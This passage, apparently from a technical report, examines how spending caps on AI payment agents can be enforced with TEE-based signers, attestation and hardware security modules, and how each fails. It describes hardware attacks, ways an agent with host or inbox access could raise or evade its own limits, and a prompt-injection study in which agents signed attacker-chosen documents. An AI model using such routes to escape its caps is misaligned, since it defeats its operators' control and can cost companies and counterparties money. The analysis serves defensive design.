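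With this arrangement, the counterparty doesn't have to request an attestation before every payment, because any other program the operator loads can't obtain the key. There are two exceptions to check for. First, whoever can edit the service's access policy can approve another measurement, much as the holder of a proxy's key can replace a smart contract's rules. Someone usually needs this power, because fixing a bug also changes the measurement. Second, the approved program might have a function that exports the key, and anyone with a copy could then ignore the limits.

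### Kinds of TEE

Commercial TEEs differ in how much they isolate and in whom a verifier has to trust.

| Type | What it isolates | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | A part of one application, called an enclave | Intel |
| Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Intel or AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine with no storage, login or outside network | Amazon |
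| Arm CCA | A whole virtual machine, on phones as well as servers | The maker of the chip and its firmware |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Memory and computation on a graphics processor | Nvidia |

TDX and SEV-SNP are meant to protect a customer even from the cloud provider. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own hypervisor isolates and measures the code, so the customer has to trust Amazon. A company that already runs everything on Amazon's servers may accept that, but its counterparties have to accept it too.

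Large AI models are too slow on ordinary processors, so running one inside a TEE requires a graphics processor as well. Protection then has to cover the main processor, the graphics processor and the connection between them. In Intel's design, TDX protects the main processor, the graphics processor has its own TEE, and an extension called TDX Connect protects the connection.

Intel has announced that its forthcoming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and focus on TDX, which can protect existing software without a redesign. Intel did not cite security as a reason, although researchers have found ways to attack both.

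The change from SGX to TDX makes the trusted code behind a spending limit harder to review. A signing program in an SGX enclave can be small enough to review completely, which was Anderson's third condition for an enforcement point, but the trusted code in a TDX machine normally includes a whole operating system. According to Intel's 2024 description, TDX attestation also builds on SGX attestation, so processors without SGX will need a replacement for that part.

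### The whole agent in a TEE

Attesting an agent's code does not limit what the agent can do, even if the entire agent runs in a TEE. The code sends text to a model and carries out the model's reply. The measurement covers the code but not its input, so it stays the same when a forged invoice leads the agent to pay a thief. If Lobstar Wilde had run in a TEE, its attestation would still have been valid while it sent its whole wallet to a stranger. When an agent calls a model on another company's servers, as many do, the agent's attestation does not cover that model.

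Attestation can protect the agent from whoever runs it. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host as the main adversary, because the host can replace the model, invent outputs or impersonate the agent. The paper cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. With suitable proofs, including attestation, outsiders can reject such forgeries, but the host can still delay, suppress or selectively disclose genuine outputs.

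A TEE can also keep several companies' secrets from one another. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) put an agent's program, its model and outside applications into separate protected virtual machines on one device, where each could check the others' attestations. This design requires trusting the firmware that keeps the machines apart (about 27,000 lines of code) but not the hypervisor (about 300,000). Queries took less than 5.15% longer than with ordinary processes.

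That figure comes from tests of two small models, with nine queries in each configuration. The tests used a prototype board because no commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available. A chatbot query took 93 seconds without protection and 98 seconds with it. The result suggests that isolating an agent need not slow it much, but commercial hardware may perform differently. The system protects prompts and model weights but does not limit an agent's spending.

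*When Agents Handle Secrets*, a May 2026 survey of this field by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, found several kinds of hardware mature enough for specific uses, but no established framework that protects an agent from end to end. Even when the model is inside a TEE, the agent's outside tools, stored data and messages to other agents often cross the TEE's boundary. The survey also treats its security goals, such as confidentiality and proof of which code ran, as narrower than the agent's safety.

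### A guardrail in a TEE

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to let developers prove that a guardrail had run while keeping the rest of their agent private.

In this design, the TEE loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. This program loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, and passes the agent's inputs and answers through the guardrail. For each answer r to a message x, the TEE signs the measurement together with Hash(x, r), so the user can confirm that this answer to this message came from the public program.

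The researchers tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and an AWS Nitro Enclave. One guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and another used Loki, a tool that checks factual claims against web searches. The guardrails and the agent's answers took 25 to 38% longer in the TEE. For example, the time for Llama Guard's check rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds. Producing an attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

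The server cost 18.5 times as much as one of Amazon's smallest servers, which cost about one cent an hour. This was mainly because the enclave keeps its whole system in memory. But the extra cost is around $130 a month, which is small for a company that lets an agent spend $50,000 a day.

Verification caught all the simulated tampering: 10 attempts with altered guardrail code, 100 with an altered attestation and 100 with an altered answer. These tests show that the checks work as designed. They didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to get unsafe text past an unaltered guardrail.

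The guardrail, Llama Guard, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. Together, these rates give it an F1 score of 0.56. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also experiment on a copy until a harmful answer gets through.

The private agent may be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, so the researchers suggest restricting it to prompts and other text that the machine cannot execute. In these tests, Llama Guard ran on an outside service. The attested program specified the request to that service, but users still had to trust the service to run the right model.

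### A signer in a TEE

A signing program, or signer, can enforce the company's cap without judging any text. It can create the payment key inside the TEE and have no function for exporting it, so that nothing else can produce a signature the network accepts. It then signs a payment only if the total for the last 24 hours, including that payment, is at most $50,000. As long as the TEE isn't compromised and the signer's code and total are correct, the agent can't move more than $50,000 in 24 hours, whatever its model outputs.

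The attestation is more useful here because the measured code contains the rule. The agent can run on any computer outside the TEE, and the operator can change its model or instructions without changing the signer's measurement. The attestation doesn't show that the signer's code is free of bugs, but reviewers can examine a short program thoroughly or prove that it respects the cap.

The signer has to interpret everything it signs. A signer that checks only the amount would approve a token allowance, which may show an amount of zero. The signer should therefore refuse any type of request that its rules don't cover.

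A TEE that protects the key without applying a rule to transfers would not be enough, because an attacker who can order transfers doesn't need to steal the key. *CDP Wallet Policies* (Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran, 2025) reports that the trading bot AIXBT lost more than 55 ether in March 2025 after an attacker got into its dashboard and ordered transfers. A limit in the signer would have applied to those orders too.

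### Restarting from an old state

The daily cap depends on a running total, which the signer may have nowhere safe to store. A Nitro Enclave has no storage, so the signer has to leave the total with the host computer. The signer can encrypt and sign the total so the host can't read or alter it, but the host can keep an old copy.

Suppose the host copies the saved state at 9:00, when the total is zero, and the signer then approves $50,000 of payments. The host restarts the signer with the 9:00 copy. The copy is genuine, so the signer accepts it and approves another $50,000. With 39 restarts, the host could empty an account holding $2 million. Attestation would not reveal the attack, because the program and its measurement are the same each time. The host could also run several copies of the signer at once, each with its own total.

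One remedy is a counter that can only go up, kept where the host can't reset it, such as in a separate tamper-resistant device or with another company. If the counter is at 7, the signer saves its new total with the number 8, raises the counter from 7 to 8, and only then releases the signature. If another copy of the signer has already raised the counter, the update fails and the signer refuses the payment. After a restart, the signer accepts only a saved state whose number matches the counter.

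If a crash occurs after the counter rises, the total may include a payment that was never sent, which makes the limit slightly stricter for a day. If the host loses the latest state, the signer can't resume and the money is stuck until someone runs a recovery procedure. That procedure needs safeguards because it could also reset the total.

The signer could instead calculate the total from payments on the blockchain. But its connection to the blockchain runs through the host, which can show it an outdated record. Even a current record omits payments that the signer has approved but the host has not yet submitted.

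Time causes a similar problem. AWS notes that Nitro Enclaves have no access to network time. If the signer relies on the host's clock, the host can move it forward a day and make the earlier payments drop out of the total. The signer therefore needs to get the time from a source it can authenticate, and to include a fresh random number in each request so that the host can't replay an old reply or hold one back for later.

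An operator that only wants to restrain its own agent can worry less about these attacks, provided the agent can't restart the host or change its clock. A counterparty has to consider them, because the operator may be able to do both. Keeping no more than $50,000 in the account the key controls avoids the problem until someone refills it.

### How Coinbase's wallets apply limits

Coinbase sells wallets whose signer runs in a Nitro Enclave, a type of TEE. Coinbase's *Security* says that private keys never leave the enclave unencrypted. The previous version of the wallets used multi-party computation, according to Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*.

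Developers can set rules for recipients, amounts and smart contracts, and Starr and colleagues state that the wallets enforce all of these within the TEE. According to an account published by AWS and co-written by a Coinbase engineer, the signer signs only after confirming that the wallet has evaluated the rules. Signing usually takes less than 200 milliseconds. According to AWS, Turnkey, another wallet company, also runs its signer and the program that evaluates its rules in Nitro Enclaves.

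The company could use such a rule for its $10,000 limit on single payments, but not for its $50,000 daily cap, because Coinbase defines its dollar limits per transaction. Coinbase also offers rolling limits in a payments library, but describes them as "client-side", meaning that they run on the customer's computer and not in the enclave. An agent that can change the software on that computer could remove these limits.

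The rules also need careful setup. According to Coinbase, the wallet accepts any type of operation that no rule mentions. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. One of the available operations signs a bare hash, and a signature on the hash of an Ethereum transaction is a signature on the transaction. An operator who writes rules only for transactions therefore also has to block hash signing, or the agent may be able to bypass the limits. A rule that covers a whole project can also override a stricter one for a single account.

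Anyone with an access key that permits managing policies can change or delete the rules, so the agent must not have one. The operator can also pause a policy without deleting it. According to AWS, developers can export their private keys and then sign payments without the enclave. Coinbase's limits can therefore restrain an agent that has neither such an access key nor access to the export function, but they do not bind the operator. A counterparty relying on these limits would need evidence that nobody had exported the private key and that the rules were still in force.

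Coinbase also has wallets specifically for agents, which *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes. The wallets cap spending per transaction and per session, and their keys are in TEEs. The post doesn't specify whether the software also checks the caps inside the TEEs. According to Coinbase's *FAQ*, the user sets both caps by hand in the wallet's settings, and agents cannot change them. A session cap limits a day's spending only if something also limits the number of sessions.

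The user signs in to these wallets with a code sent by email, so an agent that can read the user's inbox might be able to sign in as the user and raise its own limits, much as agents did in the tests Jungco reported. A TEE would not prevent this, because the signer would apply a limit that appeared to come from the user.

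## How hardware attestation has been broken, and who could do it

The $50,000 daily cap in a TEE fails if an attacker can read the payment key from protected memory or obtain a valid attestation for a program that isn't running. With a forged attestation, the attacker can convince a counterparty that the capped signer controls an account when an ordinary program has the key. The attacker might also get a key management service to release a key to the wrong program.

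The table lists five attacks on server processors that researchers published between October 2025 and November 2026. Some require the attacker to control the BIOS, the software that starts a server before its hypervisor loads.

| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gains | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, October 2025 (Intel, AMD) | Physical access and control of the host's software | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestations, and secret keys from Intel and AMD machines | Out of scope |
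| Fabricked, April 2026 (AMD) | Hypervisor and BIOS | None | Forged attestations, and reading and changing protected memory | Firmware fix |
| DDRop, September 2026 (Intel, AMD) | One brief physical visit, plus hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | Forged attestations and access to protected memory on Intel TDX, with less effect on AMD | Out of scope |
| Mior, November 2026 (AMD) | Hypervisor and BIOS | A plug-in device such as a graphics card | Forged attestations, and reading and changing protected memory | Firmware fix, partly still to come |
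| Skyfall, November 2026 (AMD) | Hypervisor | None | Secrets from a protected machine, but no forgery | Microcode and firmware fixes |

### Attacks that need physical access

*Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on TEEs that costs less than $1,000 and uses secondhand parts and tools that a hobbyist can use. Earlier research put the cost at about $170,000, and companies that build on TEEs have often argued that physical attacks require a laboratory and expensive equipment. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's label for a machine with current security fixes. With that key they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, protected or not. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged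 attestation contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

The attack also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. A server that runs a large model in a TEE needs separate attestations for its main processor and its graphics processor. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the main processor's attestation, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the work without any protection. A customer relying on these attestations to confirm which model had answered would not have noticed.

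On AMD's hardware, the researchers recovered ECDSA signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. Ordinary Ethereum accounts use the same signature scheme, so a similar attack might steal the payment key directly, without breaking the attestation. The researchers tested one widely used software library, and a signer built on another could be easier or harder to attack.

The DDRop attack is cheaper and needs less time at the machine. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists $159 in parts for a small circuit board that someone can install in minutes, after which the attacker works entirely through software. The price assumes a batch of ten and leaves out labor and development, but the researchers have published their designs, so a later attacker can skip much of the development.

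Intel TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory protection. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory only in the default mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could forge their own machine's attestation in either mode. The stronger mode therefore helps protect a company's payment key from its host, but it doesn't assure a counterparty that the company's attestation is genuine.

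### Attacks that need only software

The Fabricked attack requires no equipment and no visit to the data center. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) assumed an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and forged attestations on a current AMD server processor with a 100% success rate. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), taking into account that the attacker must already have administrator rights. That requirement makes the flaw less urgent for most customers, but protecting against such an administrator is the purpose of a TEE.

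Mior attacks the same part of AMD's chips through a separate flaw. It gave the researchers access to a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, they made a malicious machine's attestation describe a harmless program. They tested only one processor model but think two older generations may be affected.

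Skyfall reveals secrets without changing anything. Researchers used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine, whose operating system they had altered to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could succeed without that alteration.

All three attacks are on AMD's processors, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent checks but gave up because Intel keeps them secret, whereas AMD has published much of its code. They mention a review by Google's security researchers that looked for this type of weakness in TDX and found none, but TDX has had other software flaws. Intel (2026) released firmware in August to fix high-severity flaws in the TDX module, and Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports critical flaws in TDX software in November.

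### Relayed connections

An attestation can mislead even when the hardware works correctly. In July 2026, researchers reported that attested connections can be relayed to another machine. The approved program may be running on a genuine machine while the user is connected to a different one that passes the attestation along. The user could then send secrets to an unprotected computer or accept answers that no guardrail has checked.

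The payment signer is less exposed to this problem if its attestation covers the account's public key, because a machine in the middle can't sign with the matching private key. A counterparty should therefore rely on the attested key, not the connection.

### What the vendors promise

A threat model lists the attackers that a product should resist. Intel, AMD and Arm exclude physical attacks from theirs, as The Hacker News (2025) reported after an earlier attack called Battering RAM. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated this position, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD announced it planned no fix. Intel and AMD also placed the DDRop attack outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. However, AMD has issued firmware as an extra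 precaution against at least one other physical attack that it called out of scope, according to *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. They also point to contractors, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access. Chuang and colleagues write that server TEEs depend on the data center operator for physical security, yet many customers' applications use them specifically to avoid trusting that operator.

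The vendors state the exclusion openly, but a counterparty who sees a valid attestation may never read it. For the company's signer, the attestation means that the program with the $50,000 cap is running, provided that nobody with physical access has tampered with any machine of that type. The condition extends beyond the company's own machine because a key extracted from one Intel processor can sign a false attestation for another computer.

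Fabricked and Mior are different because they broke AMD's explicit promise that customers need not trust the hypervisor or the BIOS. AMD has treated both attacks as flaws to fix.

### What firmware can fix

AMD released firmware against Fabricked for its main server processors between November 26 and December 15, 2025, about four months before it published the flaw. Fixes for most of the embedded versions followed in January and February 2026. For the later attacks, AMD lists security firmware against Mior and microcode against Skyfall, both dated August 12, 2026. Microcode changes how the processor carries out instructions. AMD also planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker and install it, so some machines will probably remain exposed well into 2027.

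A counterparty can check the attestation for some of these fixes. AMD publishes the minimum firmware versions that a machine protected against Fabricked should report, and the counterparty can reject anything older. This check doesn't work against TEE.fail, because someone with an extracted Intel key can write any version into the attestation. It doesn't work against DDRop either, because that attack succeeds on fully updated machines.

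The physical attacks work because the processor can't tell whether encrypted data in memory is the latest version, and because identical data can produce identical encrypted data. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode can't change this on existing processors, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. New hardware could add the missing protection, but it would have to avoid slowing down servers with very large memories. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, compared with as much as a terabyte on servers. A payment signer would fit easily in 512 megabytes, but on a server it is exposed to these attacks because Intel chose weaker encryption to support much larger programs.

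Schlüter and colleagues identified two faults that together made Fabricked possible. AMD could correct one in firmware, which is enough to stop the attack. The other may be in the hardware, and the researchers couldn't determine whether fixing it requires a new generation of processors.

Even when a flaw is fixed promptly, potential attackers may know about it before the public does. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it the following April. Cloud providers have to hear of such flaws before their customers so that they can install the fixes, but in this threat model the provider is a possible attacker. Until the flaw is made public, a counterparty doesn't know to withdraw its trust.

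### Who has the access

All five attacks require control of the host, and two also require physical access to the machine. An agent that can only send payment requests to a signer has neither, however capable its model is, but an operator may have both. The same TEE can therefore constrain the agent but not protect a counterparty who distrusts the operator, depending on where the machine is.

If the company owns the server, its staff control the hypervisor and the BIOS and can open the case. They could potentially carry out every attack in the table, and the parts cost far less than the agent is allowed to spend in a day. The company has no reason to steal its own money, but it may want to escape the limit. Suppose a supplier ships goods on credit because an attested signer prevents the company from moving more than $50,000 a day out of an account holding $2 million. If the company were about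 to fail, its owners could extract the key and empty the account in an afternoon, and the supplier might still see a valid attestation. The TEE still protects the company from its own agent, which may be all the company wanted.

A company that rents a virtual machine from a large public cloud controls neither the hypervisor nor the BIOS, and it can't enter the data center. To attack the signer, it would need an accomplice on the provider's staff or a way into the provider's systems. Rezabek (2026) observes that in an ordinary cloud, a single company often supplies the hardware, manages the host and runs the protected machine, or several companies do so under contract. A large provider also has far more to lose from such a fraud than it could gain from one customer's account. A counterparty can therefore give the attestation considerable weight, but only if it trusts the provider as well as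 the chip.

The machine also has to be in the cloud. A basic Intel or AMD attestation shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is, so a company could claim to rent from Google while running the server in its own office. Rezabek notes that Microsoft and Google already sign some evidence about machines in their clouds, though each uses its own format. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, has designed a protocol that combines the chip maker's attestation with evidence from the data center's operator. Intel has announced a similar feature called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Another option is to accept only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place.

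If the company rents an entire physical server, it may run its own hypervisor, which is all that Skyfall needs. But Schlüter and colleagues note that cloud providers restrict changes to the firmware on such servers, which makes Fabricked and Mior harder to carry out.

Some blockchain networks let anyone contribute a server and trust any server with a valid attestation. This is the weakest case, because the host has physical access and nobody knows whom to sue. One dishonest host can also harm the whole network. Secret Network, which runs smart contracts on private data, gave every server a copy of the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues showed that they could obtain it by attacking a single machine. If the company ran its signer on an anonymous host, the host could steal the payment key, so the TEE would protect neither the counterparty nor the company. An earlier paper, which describes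 an attack on older memory, recommends that such networks stop letting just anyone run a trusted server.

Networks can reduce this risk by restricting who may host. Chuang and colleagues also attacked BuilderNet, a Flashbots system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions. Flashbots replied that the attack was on a test copy in a laboratory, and that the real system restricts where operators may run their machines. If this restriction works, BuilderNet's users rely on the data centers as well as the processors, much as users of a public cloud do.

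### When the agent runs the servers

An agent that administers the company's servers may have access that an ordinary payment agent lacks. If it has administrator rights on the signer's host, it may control the hypervisor, which Skyfall requires. If it can also replace the BIOS, which administrators can do remotely on many servers, it could carry out Fabricked on an unpatched machine, and also Mior if the server has a suitable device. The researchers have published code for both attacks. DDRop still needs a person to install the board, but an agent that arranges maintenance could conceivably hire someone to do it.

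An agent that controls the host may be able to reset a poorly designed signer's running total without breaking the TEE.

A cap in a TEE is therefore independent of the agent only if the agent has no administrator rights on the signer's host and no way to get them, such as by reading a stored password or persuading the IT staff. The company can arrange this by running the signer in a separate cloud account that the agent can't manage. A counterparty relying on the cap should ask who administers that account, because the attestation doesn't identify the administrator.

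## Hardware security modules: keys that cannot be copied

A hardware security module (HSM) is a device that signs without releasing its keys. It is usually a card in a server or a box on a network. Banks use HSMs to process card payments, and the companies that issue website certificates use them to sign those certificates. Unlike a TEE, an HSM has its own processor and memory inside a casing built to resist attack, so someone who takes over the server doesn't get the key. Stronger models erase their keys when sensors detect drilling, opening or abnormal voltages.

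A hardware security module (HSM) protects the company's payment key from theft, but a standard HSM signs whatever an authorized caller submits. An agent that can call the HSM can get a signature on a $60,000 payment as easily as on a $60 one. The HSM enforces a spending rule only if it can read the payment and apply the rule itself, or if it requires approval from someone other than the agent.

### What the device sees

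Most programs communicate with an HSM through PKCS#11, a standard set of commands. An administrator first instructs the device to generate a key pair. The device returns the public key and a handle, which is a number that refers to the private key. The handle contains no part of the key and means nothing outside the current session, as Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, explain. The $7,000 invoice might then go through these steps:

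1. The agent's payment tool drafts the transaction and sends it to a server connected to the HSM.
2. The server logs in to the HSM and opens a session.
3. The server hashes the transaction and sends the HSM the handle, the name of the signature algorithm, and the hash.
4. The HSM checks that the session is valid and that this key may sign. It then computes the signature and returns it.
5. The server sends the signed transaction to the network.

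The HSM receives only a 32-byte hash, which looks random whatever the amount is, so it can't recover the payment details. For Ethereum, the server usually does the hashing because many HSMs don't support Ethereum's hash function.

The HSM's own rules restrict how a key is used, but not which payments it signs. An administrator can let a key sign but not decrypt, and can forbid the device from releasing it. Some models can also require several people to insert smartcards before a key becomes active, or limit how many signatures the key can make. A limit of ten signatures a day wouldn't cap the company's spending, because a single signature can move the whole balance.

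Even an HSM that can interpret transactions may have a mode in which it doesn't. Ledger, which sells HSM-based systems to institutions, offers a mode called raw signing for blockchains that its system doesn't support. Customers have to request it. Ledger's *Raw Signing Explainer and Best Practices* warns that in this mode the HSM signs transactions without interpreting them, and that no operator approves them on a personal device.

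### Four arrangements for the company's key

| Arrangement | What the system checks before signing | Who can get around the $50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HSM behind a server | The server's login and the key's permitted uses | Anyone who controls the server or has its login |
| HSM running policy code | The payment itself, against the limits | Whoever can change the code or the limits |
| Cloud key service | The caller's identity, network and similar conditions | Any approved caller, or whoever can edit the conditions |
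| Hardware wallet | A person's confirmation on the device | That person, or anyone with a copy of the key |

With a plain HSM, the limits are in the server's code. Sambrook and Sovio measured how much the hardware contributes without such code. They let three AI models sign documents and planted instructions in the material the models read. When the private key was in an ordinary file, the attack extracted it in 8 of 36 attempts. When the key was in a software emulation of an HSM, there was no file to read, and all 36 attempts failed. But in 18 of 108 other attempts, the agent asked the emulated HSM to sign a document the attacker had chosen, and it did. The researchers had told the models to follow all instructions, so these rates don't indicate how often an ordinary agent would be fooled.

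Sambrook and Sovio then put checks in front of the HSM. If the operator knows the exact document in advance, it can register the document's hash before the agent starts, and the server rejects anything else. This stopped all 108 attempts. The protection is weaker if the operator can't identify the document in advance. In one such test, a second AI model compared each request with the user's instructions and approved every one, including those for the attacker's document. Only a rule that sent such requests to a person prevented the signatures. A company rarely knows its invoices in advance, but its server can still compare each amount with the limits.

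The checks also have to cover every way of using the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn against sharing the agent's key with ordinary developer tools that access the HSM directly. An agent that can run commands on the same machine could use such a tool to get signatures and bypass the checks.

The second arrangement moves the limits into the HSM. Some manufacturers let customers load their own programs, and some companies sell HSMs with a policy program already installed. The server sends the whole payment, and the HSM reads the amount and recipient, applies the limits, then hashes the payment and signs it. The HSM has to compute the hash itself, or a dishonest server could send it a $50 payment with the hash of a $60,000 one.

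Ledger's *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) describes a system in which a person uses a hardware device to set the HSM's policy. The policy can depend on the amount, the recipient or the time of day, and can require, for example, three of five signatures including the finance chief's. Ledger's *Keep Your Signing Keys On-Premise Without Giving Up Modern Custody* (2026) describes another version, which splits the work between two sets of HSMs. Ledger operates one set, which checks the spending limits and approved recipients. The other set, in the customer's own data center, signs. Ledger states that it has no access to the rules. A counterparty would want evidence of that, and evidence that the signing HSMs reject any request the first set hasn't approved.

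An HSM can store the running total itself, so its host can't reset the total by restoring an old copy, as a TEE's host might. But a company usually runs at least two HSMs in case one fails. If two HSMs keep separate totals and each has a $50,000 daily limit, together they can approve $100,000 a day. To keep the combined limit at $50,000, they need either a shared total or a limit of $25,000 each.

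Any signer, whether in an HSM or a TEE, also counts a payment when it signs, which may be long before the money moves. Ordinary Ethereum transactions don't expire. If the agent receives the signed transactions, it could collect $50,000 of them every day for a week and submit all $350,000 at once. The operator would have no chance to notice the first bad payment and stop the rest. A cap in the account's contract avoids this because it counts payments as they leave the account.

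A cloud key service lets customers use HSMs that a cloud company runs. Its access conditions can restrict which program may use the key, from which network, and with which algorithm. These conditions describe the caller, and the service typically receives only a hash of the payment, so it can't check the amount against the $50,000 limit. The conditions are more useful when they restrict the key to a program in a TEE, as in Coinbase's arrangement, because that program can check the limits.

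A hardware wallet is a small device with a secure chip, a screen and a way to confirm requests. According to Ledger, the chip in its wallets controls the screen directly, so software on the connected computer can't alter what the owner sees. The owner needs a reliable screen because pressing a button signals agreement without showing what is being agreed to. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who controls the screen can display a harmless request while the owner approves a different one. A security key for logging in to websites is a poor substitute because it usually has a button but no screen.

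### Hardware wallets for agents in practice

*The trust policy layer for agent spending and delegation* (Bound, 2026) describes a design in which a Ledger device co-signs payments above $5,000. The device is supposed to show the recipient, the amount and how much of the period's limit the agent has used. However, the paper presents a prototype that a team built in a weekend at a programming competition, and it lists "Real Ledger DMK integration" as a next step (DMK is Ledger's software kit for developers). The demonstration therefore shows a contract that requires two signatures, but it isn't evidence that a hardware device produced the second one. The contract checks only that the signature matches an address, whether or not a device produced it.

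Bound also lists an HSM that enforces signing policies as agent-independent because it is physically separate from the agent. That label is justified only if the HSM reads the payment and the agent can't change the policy. Physical separation alone isn't enough, since a plain HSM is just as separate and will sign a $60,000 payment.

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, connected its agents to Ledger devices in March 2026. According to MoonPay (2026), the agent prepares trades and transfers, and the user approves each one on the device. Coin-Turk, a Turkish news site, reported that users could also set limits enforced in the hardware, such as $500 per transaction, but MoonPay's announcement doesn't mention such limits. Ledger's *Securing Your Agents With A Hardware Root of Trust* (2026), published a month later, describes the integration as requiring a button press for every transaction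 and presents spending rules in an HSM as a plan for the third quarter.

In July, Ledger was inviting customers to ask about early access to those rules. In late November, they were missing from Ledger's page of tools for agents. The page does list Agent Intent, a queue that holds an agent's proposals until the owner approves or rejects them on a device. Agent Intent is in beta, and Ledger advises connecting it only to low-value accounts. With either product, the company's agent couldn't pay even a $20 bill at night unless somebody was awake to confirm it.

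### What a FIPS 140-3 validation covers

Sellers of HSMs often advertise validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and a program run jointly by the US and Canada then issues a certificate at one of four levels. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the device must erase its unprotected keys when someone opens a cover, and at Level 4 it must detect an attack on the casing from any direction. The laboratory also checks that the device implements approved algorithms correctly and separates the roles of users and administrators.

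The certificate applies to specific versions of the hardware and firmware in a specific configuration. A firmware update or a customer's own policy code may fall outside it. A counterparty should therefore look up the certificate and compare the versions listed with those the company uses. The program was due to move certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list in September 2026.

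The validation doesn't cover the server that sends the requests, the people who have its password, or the payments the HSM signs. A company could truthfully say that its payment key is in a Level 3 HSM even if its agent can use the key without limit.

### What key attestation proves

An HSM's key attestation is a signed statement that a genuine device holds a particular key, whereas a TEE's attestation identifies a program. The signature is made with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The attestation typically also includes whether the device generated the attested key, whether that key can be exported, and what it may be used for. Google provides these attestations for keys in its cloud HSMs. The counterparty can check that the attested public key is the one that controls the company's account.

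Breckenridge and colleagues point out that attestation can provide assurance only about keys that the device created, because someone may have kept a copy of an imported key. Attestation also doesn't show who can request signatures or which limits a server applies before the device signs.

Even a key that the device created may have copies. HSM owners need backups, since a broken device could otherwise lock up the company's money permanently. Many HSMs can encrypt a key so that only another HSM with the right credentials can load it. The counterparty should ask whether the same policy applies to every copy.

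Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish keys that the owner can extract from keys that nobody can. The keys in a hardware cryptocurrency wallet are usually extractable, because the wallet derives them from a recovery phrase, a list of words that the owner writes down and can use to rebuild the keys elsewhere. If the company's finance director gets tired of approving payments and types the phrase into the agent's computer, the agent can produce both signatures for the $7,000 invoice. An attestation of the wallet's key would still be valid.

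The researchers found that Ledger's hardware could support an attested key that the owner can't extract, but this would need a purpose-built app because the apps Ledger ships don't provide such a key. They built their own version for phones. On Android, the secure hardware can attest that a key requires a fingerprint or similar check for every signature. On an iPhone, that assurance comes from the app, so the counterparty must also trust that nobody has tampered with the operating system. Because the owner can't extract the key, someone must be able to appoint a new co-signer if the device is lost, and whoever has that power can also bypass the original co-signer.

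### A genuine device that signed for an intruder

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. In 2011 an intruder used keys inside its HSM to obtain at least 531 false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on June 17, reached its certificate-issuing servers on July 1, and produced the first false certificate on July 10.

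DigiNotar kept its HSM in a physically secured room, and staff needed smartcards to activate the keys. The company had no records of when they did this. But logs showed that some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which is possible only while a key is active. This suggests that staff had left keys active, so an intruder who controlled the servers could use the keys without a smartcard.

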